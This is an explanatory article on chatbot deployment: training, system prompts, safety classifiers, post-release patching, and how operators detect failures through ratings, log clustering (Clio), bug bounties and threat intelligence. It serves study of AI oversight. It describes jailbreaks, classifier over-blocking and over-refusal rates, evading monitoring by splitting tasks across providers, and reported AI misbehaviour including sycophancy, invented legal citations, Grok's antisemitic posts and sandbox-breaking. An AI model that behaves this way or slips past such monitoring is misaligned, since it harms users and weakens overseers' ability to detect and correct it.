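# Cheap, reversible errors and repeated patching in chatbot deployment

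## How a hosted chatbot is trained, released and changed

A hosted chatbot is a conversational AI program that runs on computers its operator controls. Users reach it through a website or an app, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are widely used examples. The companies know when they release a chatbot that it will sometimes give wrong or harmful answers. They watch for failures in production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released model, and correct what they find within hours to weeks. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this practice iterative deployment and lists it among the company's safety principles.

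### Training the model

A chatbot is built on a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers (the weights, or parameters) and code that uses them to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are largely random. The training software keeps adjusting the weights by small amounts, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. The model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks.

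A sentence can usually continue in several plausible ways ("she turned" might be followed by "right", "around" or "back"), and the software chooses among them partly at random. The same question can therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and an engineer may have to ask it many times to reproduce a reported failure. The engineer also cannot look up the faulty sentence and rewrite it because, according to OpenAI, the weights reflect patterns in the training text and do not store copies of it.

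Developers call this first stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but has not been trained as an assistant. Given a question, a base model may write another question, because questions on the internet are often followed by more questions.

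Fine-tuning turns the base model into one that answers prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. Trainers first adjust the model's weights towards a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software changes the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the ratings come from people or from a second model that imitates people's judgments.

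Developers choose what goes into the rating. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Each signal has its own weight, and changing the weights can change the chatbot's manner, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. More generally, Bengio and colleagues point out that people's approval is only a rough stand-in for good behaviour. Raters make mistakes and have biases, and a model trained on their approval may learn to pander to them. RLHF makes good answers more common but does not guarantee that any particular answer will be good.

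Before releasing a new version, OpenAI runs it through sets of test questions and safety checks, has experienced staff talk to it, and tries it on a small number of users. The company concedes that these tests will not catch everything.

### From model to service

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, using OpenAI's products as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A hosted service of this kind consists of model weights, standing instructions, filters and monitoring, and its operator can change any of these separately.

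The standing instructions are the system prompt, a text that the operator places before every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the text in Claude's apps supplies current information, such as the names of the company's latest models, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes dated versions, and Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found two for Claude Haiku 4.5, one from October 2025 and one from January 2026. Users saw the same model name after the instructions changed in January.

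A system prompt can reduce a chatbot's harmful responses without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report published with the model, includes a comparison from September 2026. Anthropic sent the same weights a set of harmful requests in seven languages, once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from its claude.ai website. With training alone, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. Adding the prompt raised this to 99.53%, which removed about nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worst of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared, but with the claude.ai prompt it came within 0.01 percentage points of the best.

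The instructions slightly increased over-refusal, the blocking or declining of harmless requests, from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic also counted many answers as failures because they went into too much practical detail, even though they discouraged the harmful act, so the bare model's 5% failure rate probably overstates the damage it would do.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it rates as harmful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, when a classifier is triggered in the company's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average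 and that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic later reduced the blocking, counting about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 that November than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Classifiers also let a company offer one model as two products. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations that work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

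A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent. The user wants the bad answer, so they have no reason to complain about it as they might about an ordinary mistake. Developers build some safeguards into the model's weights by training it to refuse, and add others through the system prompt and classifiers. A jailbreak may have to get past several of these. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks.

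Because every conversation passes through the operator's machines, the operator can keep logs. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and excludes business customers' data by default. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation may still be used for training, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that authorised staff may view users' content for a limited set of purposes, including improving the models, and that the company records all such access.

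Rules on how long an operator keeps chat logs determine how much data it can search for failures. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### What an operator can change after release

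A patch is any change that an operator makes after release to stop an observed failure, whether to the instructions, the filters or the model. On a hosted service, users receive it without installing anything. How soon they receive it depends on which part changes. Changing the system prompt only requires editing text, and changing a filter can be nearly as quick. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, one of its new classifiers covered work on building rival AI models. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised that classifier to pass such requests to an Opus model. Further fine-tuning takes more work but does not require repeating pre-training. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year.

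When Anthropic patches Claude by updating the system prompt, the change applies to its own apps but not to the API. Businesses that build on Claude through the API write their own prompts, and Anthropic encourages them to include safety instructions.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run copies on computers that the maker neither owns nor monitors. Bengio and colleagues write that the maker cannot recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent or trace. The maker may publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and people who like a flaw in the old one will keep using it. Only safeguards trained into the weights are sure to come with the download, and further training can undo them. OpenAI therefore advises anyone planning to share weights to consider first how a malicious party could modify the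 model.

### One turn of the correction loop

The correction loop is the cycle of releasing a model, finding its failures in use, fixing them and releasing it again. For example, a company might release a new version of its chatbot that sometimes tells users a teaspoon holds 15 millilitres, the volume of a tablespoon, instead of 5.

The first wrong answer goes out that morning. A user bakes biscuits with three times the proper amount of baking soda, throws them away, and clicks thumbs down. A dozen others do the same over the next day. An employee who reviews negative feedback notices the cluster and confirms the failure by asking the chatbot the question a hundred times, getting the wrong volume in eleven of the answers. On Friday morning an engineer adds the correct volumes to the system prompt, checks that other kitchen questions still get sensible answers, and releases the new prompt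 to all users. The repair delay, the time from a failure's first appearance to when a fix reaches users, is three days.

The fault is still in the weights, so a business that uses the model through the API with its own system prompt still gets the wrong volume. The company therefore adds correct conversions to the examples for its next round of fine-tuning and adds the teaspoon question to the tests that later versions must pass. Once a new version passes without the line in the prompt, the engineer deletes that line. The new version is released with some other fault, and the company repeats the process.

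Fable 5 went through part of this cycle with a far more serious subject. In tests before release, Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that it had room to improve on child safety. The case therefore shows how a company repairs failures, but not how users discover them. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and left fixing the weights to later releases.

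Three months later, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, depended on the system prompt in the same way. In extended test conversations about child safety, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 88% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error. With the claude.ai prompt, the figures were 100% for Fable 5.1 and 98% for Fable 5. On this measure, the quick fix in the prompt was still working, but the slower fix had not yet produced a visible improvement.

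Hosted chatbots have mostly behaved acceptably so far, but the reason is disputable. Training may be good enough that a chatbot would do nearly as well without patches. Or training may leave many faults in place, which operators remove before they do much damage. Or neither may matter very much, because the usual mistakes have minor consequences, such as a spoiled batch of biscuits. All three explanations can be partly true, but they support different forecasts. If training is the main reason, the same methods have a fair chance of working for AI systems with more freedom to act. If the main reason is fast correction, good behaviour depends on someone noticing each failure and repairing it in time. If it is low stakes, the record is poor evidence of how the same models would do in a job where one mistake can do serious harm.

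## Why a single bad answer usually cost little

Most bad chatbot answers did little lasting harm because they were only text. Somebody had to believe an answer and act on it before it caused harm, and people could often find a better answer by searching. The conversation soon ended, and the operator could change the service for everyone at once. Each of these limits has failed in at least one well-documented case. All users of a chatbot share one model, so its mistakes recur across many conversations and small losses add up.

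### Limits on the damage

People can check an answer before they act on it. Microsoft counted on this when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the service told users they were dealing with an AI system, linked to the web pages behind its summaries and advised them to read those pages.

Checking a chatbot's answer helps only if people believe what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described how a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. ChatGPT invented several court decisions. Schwartz knew of free websites for looking up cases, and he searched for one of the decisions but couldn't find it. He still submitted it to the court because he did not think ChatGPT could make up a case. A colleague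 signed the filing without reading any of the decisions it cited. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

The human step between an answer and an action protects vulnerable users less, and some of them have died after conversations with chatbots. That step can also disappear when an agent (a model that takes actions with tools) acts without asking.

Much of what chatbots told people was already available elsewhere. Bing based its factual answers on high-ranking web pages, so when it repeated something harmful from one of them, it gave the user little that a search would not have. This does not apply when a model invents material or combines scattered facts into something more useful than the originals. Microsoft warned that Bing sometimes added statements that were not in its search results, especially when users asked for calculations, financial figures, exact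 dates or prices.

A correct answer nearby also helps only people who look for it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare.

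In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, over a wrong answer from its chatbot. The tribunal found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website over another. Air Canada gave no details of the chatbot's technology, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The case is therefore better evidence of what a wrong answer can cost than of how often language models give one.

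Ending a conversation can contain a failure because the next chat starts afresh, and Microsoft used this to repair Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of the preview, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported that users thought the chatbot was getting moody. GeekWire reported that one conversation unsettled the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose so much that he could not sleep afterwards.

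On 17 February, ten days after unveiling the chatbot, Microsoft limited each session to five questions, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. In its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft explained that the context had to be cleared after each session to keep the model from getting confused. It also said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap stopped the failure without affecting most users, though it did not correct the model's behaviour in long chats.

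Some users soon asked for the return of longer chats. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* described the cap on chat length as a response to a handful of cases that internal testing would not typically find. In May, Microsoft (2023) announced chat history and persistent chats. Ending a conversation is a weaker barrier with features like these, because users can return to an old chat.

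Text can also leave the conversation, as the invented decisions did when Schwartz's firm filed them in court. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and produced antisemitic stereotypes. It also accused an X account of celebrating the deaths of children, although the account's owner appeared to have no connection with the woman in the video being discussed, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). These posts could do harm without anyone taking Grok's advice. xAI deleted many of them, but users had taken screenshots. A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler*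 (2025).

xAI could at least stop all the posts at once. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's explanation: an update on the evening of 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use, and it was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. NPR traced the behaviour to a recent addition to the system prompt, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On either account, one central change had altered Grok's replies across X.

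xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, but this did not settle the matter. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to find a balance through the system prompt, and blamed poor material in the underlying model for his difficulty, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reported.

The table compares the four cases, but the times are not strictly comparable because the Bing figure starts at the product's unveiling and the two legal cases have no recorded date for a technical fix.

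| Failure | Who bore the cost | Time to first fix | Means of repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023: repetitive or hostile replies in long chats | Users who met the replies, then users who wanted long chats | 10 days from unveiling to the cap | 5 turns per session and 50 per day | Published accounts of the chats, and a looser cap |
| Air Canada, answer given in November 2022, ruling in 2024: wrong refund rule | Moffatt, then the airline | 89 days until the airline admitted the error; no repair date in the ruling | A promised update to the chatbot, and damages | A ruling that the airline is responsible for its chatbot's answers |
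| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023: invented court decisions | The opposing side, the court, and the lawyers and their firm | 14 days until the airline's lawyers questioned the cases; 85 until Schwartz's side began to admit the truth | A fine, and letters to the judges falsely named as authors | The same error in many later cases |
| Grok, July 2025: antisemitic posts | The people and groups attacked, and xAI | 16 hours until xAI disabled the chatbot | Instruction removed, posts deleted, code rewritten | Screenshots, the Turkish ban and the Polish complaint |

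Microsoft raised Bing's cap in steps, reaching 20 turns per session and 200 per day by 25 March 2023, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The cap had been a quick way to gain time. No similar measure helped Moffatt. The wrong rule looked like ordinary customer service, and it did visible damage only when the airline refused the refund.

### One model, many conversations

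Suppose that 1,000 travel agents each have a 1% chance of learning the wrong refund rule, independently of one another. About ten of them will misinform their customers. Now suppose that one chatbot serves all those customers, and that it too has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong rule. The expected number of misinformed customers is the same, but there is now a 99% chance that nobody gets the wrong rule and a 1% chance that everybody does. (In practice a faulty chatbot might misinform only some of them, since its answers vary.)

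A shared model makes large losses possible even when each customer's risk is no higher than before. It also makes errors easier to fix, because a problem is more likely to be noticed when it affects a thousand people than when it affects one, and a single patch can help them all.

Invented citations show how small harms accumulate. One false citation makes the other side spend some hours searching and takes up the court's time. The client may also lose a real argument that the lawyer could have made instead. When the *Mata* story broke, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that expectation naive. By then, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed 116 court cases involving AI-invented material, 20 of them from May 2025.

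Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of such decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the list held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year, and that judges were complaining that the problem distracted them from the merits of their cases. By 10 October 2026 the list had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026).

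This growth may reflect more lawyers using chatbots and courts getting better at catching invented citations, so it does not prove that chatbots invent them more often than in 2023. But after three years of new models, chatbots clearly still make this error. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering have not eliminated it either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

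### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has specified when an AI's mistakes are harmless enough to correct as they occur. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of the AI's decisions matters much, so only its average behaviour over long periods is important. These periods are much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people, since either could make retraining impossible.

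Christiano compares the AI with an aligned model, meaning one that makes the decisions its overseers would want. The comparison uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) bounds the difference in utility that one decision can make. To measure it, Christiano imagines that the AI gives one output or another at a certain step and that an aligned model makes every later decision. The difference in expected utility between any two outputs is at most ρ.
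- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. By the time the AI makes decision number t + k, its developers have been able to train it on everything up to decision t.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is to keep total loss, relative to the aligned model, within a constant factor of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). If T quadruples, the permitted total loss doubles, so the permitted loss per decision halves. An AI that meets the target may do badly at first, but its average performance approaches that of the aligned model over time.

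The product ρk is roughly the most damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. If that is small compared with everything at stake, the bound is reassuring. But if k decisions are enough to destroy most of what people care about, an AI can stay within the bound and still cause a catastrophe, even if its average performance later improves.

Low stakes also make it less important to predict what users will ask. Suppose a new tax law comes into force and people start asking a chatbot about it. The chatbot may answer badly for a while, but each answer loses at most ρ, and after about k decisions the developers can train it on the new questions. Without low stakes, they would have to make sure the model handled questions nobody had asked yet, because the first wrong answer might be disastrous.

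To argue for the bound, Christiano first splits the total loss into single decisions. He starts with a sequence in which the aligned model decides everything, then hands decisions over to the actual AI one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover changes the expected utility by the difference between the two models' outputs at that step. These differences add up to the total loss, so a training method that keeps their sum low also keeps the total loss low.

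Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps, provably does this when the loss function is convex and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so steps downhill lead towards the lowest point. The loss functions of neural networks, including those behind chatbots, are not convex, so the proof does not apply to them. Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because any weakness in the training method should also make the aligned model harder to find. A fair comparison would be with the best model that training can reach. He considers this argument plausible and says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

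The proof also assumes that developers can score each decision by its true effect on utility. In practice they can't, because some effects take years to appear. They rely instead on stand-ins such as people's ratings, and retraining on a misleading stand-in can reinforce a fault. When stakes are low, developers have time to correct a model, but they still need to recognise which answers are bad.

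Christiano thinks a world of low-stakes decisions could still be very dangerous. He imagines one with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, each step may look harmless while the overall situation gets worse. Flattery like GPT-4o's might be a mild example, since no single compliment matters much.

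### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and a new fault causes 35 failures in every 100,000 conversations. If the operator takes five days to get a fix to users, the fault causes 35,000 failures a day and 175,000 in total.

If each failure costs 5 cents, perhaps a few seconds of a user's time, 175,000 failures cost $8,750. If each costs $500, the total is $87.5 million. The model is equally reliable and the operator equally quick in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how people use the answers.

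Suppose nearly all failures cost 5 cents, but one in a million costs $10 million. The expected number of expensive failures during the five days is 0.175, so the expected loss from them is $1.75 million, or 200 times the cost of all the ordinary failures. If they occur independently, there is about an 84% chance that none happens before the repair. The operator would then lose only $8,750 and could easily conclude that the fault was harmless. The average cost of the failures observed so far can therefore leave out most of the risk.

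Repairing the fault in one day instead of five would reduce failures proportionally, to 35,000, and the expected loss from the expensive ones to $350,000. That is still far more than the ordinary failures cost, so this operator should also look for ways to make the worst outcome less expensive or less likely.

With the same numbers, k in Christiano's condition is 500 million for the five-day delay, counting each conversation as one decision. If no conversation can cost more than 5 cents, ρk is $25 million, the loss if every conversation for five days went as badly as possible. If a single conversation can cost $10 million, ρk is $5 quadrillion, many times the world's yearly economic output. Such conversations are extremely rare, but ρ measures only the worst case, so the bound is too large to be useful.

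### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Public databases record some of the rare, serious failures. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The OECD monitor collects news reports automatically in several languages, while human editors review each case for the AI Incident Database. This difference helps explain why the monitor can count more incidents in a month than the database does in a year.

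Neither figure measures the chance that a chatbot conversation will cause harm. Calculating that would require the number of harmful conversations and the total number of conversations, and the databases contain neither. They cover many kinds of AI, and one entry may stand for a single wrong answer or for thousands. For example, Stanford HAI describes Grok's July posts as one incident, although they reached people around the world.

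*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. The largest group, with 27 entries, concerned scams and impersonation, and 18 entries concerned robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Only 11 concerned chatbots and the risks of self-harm, violence or damage to relationships. Another 19 concerned errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, and many of those errors began with a chatbot's false answer.

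Entry dates can also mislead, because many of the 148 incidents had happened in earlier years. Atherton added a cluster from Kosovo after deciding to search the local press there, and he warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Stanford HAI adds that the database favours English-language news and highly visible cases. Minor errors, such as a spoiled batch of biscuits, will never appear in it, and neither will serious mistakes that users did not notice or report.

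## How failures are found after release, and which go unnoticed

A company can repair a failure only after somebody has recognised it. The repair delay therefore includes the time until the model gives a bad answer and a user, an employee, a monitoring program or an outsider finds that answer and identifies the error. Users noticed the teaspoon error within a day because it ruined their biscuits. A chatbot that overstated how long cooked rice keeps might go uncorrected for much longer, because people who fell ill could suspect several other meals.

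### Ratings and user reports

Ratings reach the company within seconds and cost it very little. The user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down and can sometimes pick a category or add a comment. However, companies give users little reason to leave ratings. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study of feedback features with eBay users and staff, found that the features often mentioned no benefit to the user. Some confirmed a submission only with a check mark that faded. Participants liked thank-you messages, and several saw them as a sign that the company would take their feedback seriously.

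A thumbs-down click also gives the developer little detail. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who work on AI safety research, describe trying Google's thumbs-down button. They could label a response as offensive or unsafe but could not explain the jailbreak that produced it. Google did not acknowledge the report.

A company can learn more by paying people to read a sample of its users' conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered the logs for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and balanced the rest across languages and characters. Trained annotators then answered set questions about the replies, such as whether the model had refused a harmless request or repeated a stock phrase.

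Meta built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and September 2025 and tracked a dozen such measures. Over-refusal in staff conversations rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions, then fell to about 20% by the fifteenth. In users' conversations it fell from over 20% to under 5%. Nie and colleagues conclude that Meta reliably corrected temporary setbacks within a few versions. This is good evidence that the correction loop works, but only for failures Meta had already thought to measure.

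### Classifiers and summaries of the logs

A safety classifier can scan every logged conversation, which human reviewers cannot do, and flag one almost immediately. But it detects only the kinds of harm its developers trained it to find. Anthropic tested its own classifiers in 2024 using Clio, a system that groups similar conversations and describes each group.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that groups similar chatbot conversations. Claude first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and uses these to sort the descriptions into clusters. Claude then gives each cluster a title and a summary. Analysts can browse the clusters on a map and look for uses nobody had predicted. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial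 conversations, Clio identified the correct broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

To check the classifiers, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score how concerning conversations were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They also flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An unflagged conversation did not necessarily contain a harmful answer, since the chatbot might have refused. Because the comparison uses Claude's scores as the standard, it would also miss any harm that both Claude and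 the classifiers overlooked.

A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a billion conversations would cost about $488,000 to analyse, so a company would probably analyse only a sample on most days. A run also leads to a repair more slowly than a classifier's flag does, because staff first have to investigate the clusters it finds. Tamkin and colleagues treat these clusters as leads and say that Anthropic does not act automatically on them alone.

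To protect privacy, Anthropic discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations when it uses Clio to study general usage. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from Clio, gives the example of a cutoff that removes clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Anthropic lifts this restriction for safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that even then, Clio is not useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

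Later work has used the logs to answer more specific questions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025, looking for conversations that might weaken users' grasp of reality or their ability to act on their own values. In 2026 Anthropic also piloted a tool called Anthropic Insights with outside research groups. According to Anthropic, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions the researchers wrote. This suits researchers who want to measure a problem they already suspect, while Clio's open-ended clusters are better suited to finding one that nobody has thought of.

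### How large a sample has to be

If a failure occurs in a small fraction p of messages, a reviewer must read about 3/p randomly chosen messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance that n messages contain no instance of the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to about 5% when pn is 3. For a failure in 1 of 200,000 messages, the reviewer must read about 600,000.

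The table applies this to a hypothetical service that handles a billion messages a day.

| Frequency of the failure | Failures per day | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that a sample of one million contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 600,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 30 million | 10% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 3 billion | 0.1% |

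If a chatbot receives a billion messages a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million messages affects about 100 people every day. A sample of a million messages will probably not contain it, and testers who try a million prompts before release will probably miss it too.

One example of a failure may also not be enough for analysts to notice it. If they see only clusters of at least 50 conversations, and the failure occurs in 1 of 200,000 conversations, they need a sample of about 10 million to expect a cluster of that size.

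These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction r of them, the sample has to grow to 3/(pr) messages, and if r is zero, no sample is large enough. For a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages, a reviewer who recognises one in ten needs a sample of six million.

*Who's in Charge?* shows that recognizing a failure can be harder than finding a conversation that contains one. It estimates that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them, or roughly 1 in 1,300, have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A random sample of 4,000 conversations would very likely include one, but a reviewer could read it and see only a supportive chat. The estimate concerns potential harm, and the paper found lower rates of conversations in which the harm appeared to have happened.

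People who read the same answer often disagree about it. Meta had three annotators choose the better of two replies, then trained models to predict their choices. Nie and colleagues tested one type of model against the choice of a single annotator picked at random. Its accuracy was about 59% to 60%, hardly better than before training. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%. Noise in the single annotators' choices had hidden this improvement. The annotators were judging how engaging the replies were, and people may agree more often about factual errors.

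### Bug bounties and threat intelligence

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic said it would pay up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a forbidden domain. By March 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

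Participants in Anthropic's bounty receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest public one. They look for a method that gets detailed answers to many of the questions, and they can send reports at any time. Anthropic grades submissions using its own scoring guide. The bounty finds jailbreaks, which ratings are unlikely to reveal, but it does not cover ordinary errors or harms outside biology. Participants must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

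Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such agreements drive some researchers away and may stop others from warning a second company with the same weakness. They also object that companies grade the reports themselves and have reason to play down a serious one. They write that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so the two have a stake in how companies treat outside testers, but sending only an automated reply to such a report is a serious failure regardless of their interests.

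Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It set this up after the US government shut down access to Fable 5, days after the model's launch, over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Reporters can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

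Threat intelligence is information about who is misusing a service and how. Companies gather it from patterns across accounts and from outside sources. Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Clio grouped them together, and investigators found a coordinated operation and removed the accounts. An attacker can avoid this kind of detection by dividing a task among several companies' models, since each company sees only its own part.

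Some evidence of misuse comes from people instead of chat logs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks. Such evidence can show what users did with the answers, which the logs do not, but it depends on someone talking to an investigator, perhaps long after the event.

### Outside researchers and the press

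Most outside researchers can test a chatbot only by sending it their own prompts. They can find problems the company has overlooked, but not how often those problems occur in other people's conversations. The Anthropic Insights pilot let a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, study real use. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. By the 3/p rule, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs in at least 1 of about 83,000 conversations. Anthropic chose the groups. The partnerships began in February, so this is a slow way to find an urgent fault.

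Researchers who find a flaw by themselves may not know whom to tell. In 2025 Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a standard report form, with rules that require researchers to protect users' privacy and do no harm
- legal and technical protection for researchers who test in good faith, so that companies do not sue them or close their accounts
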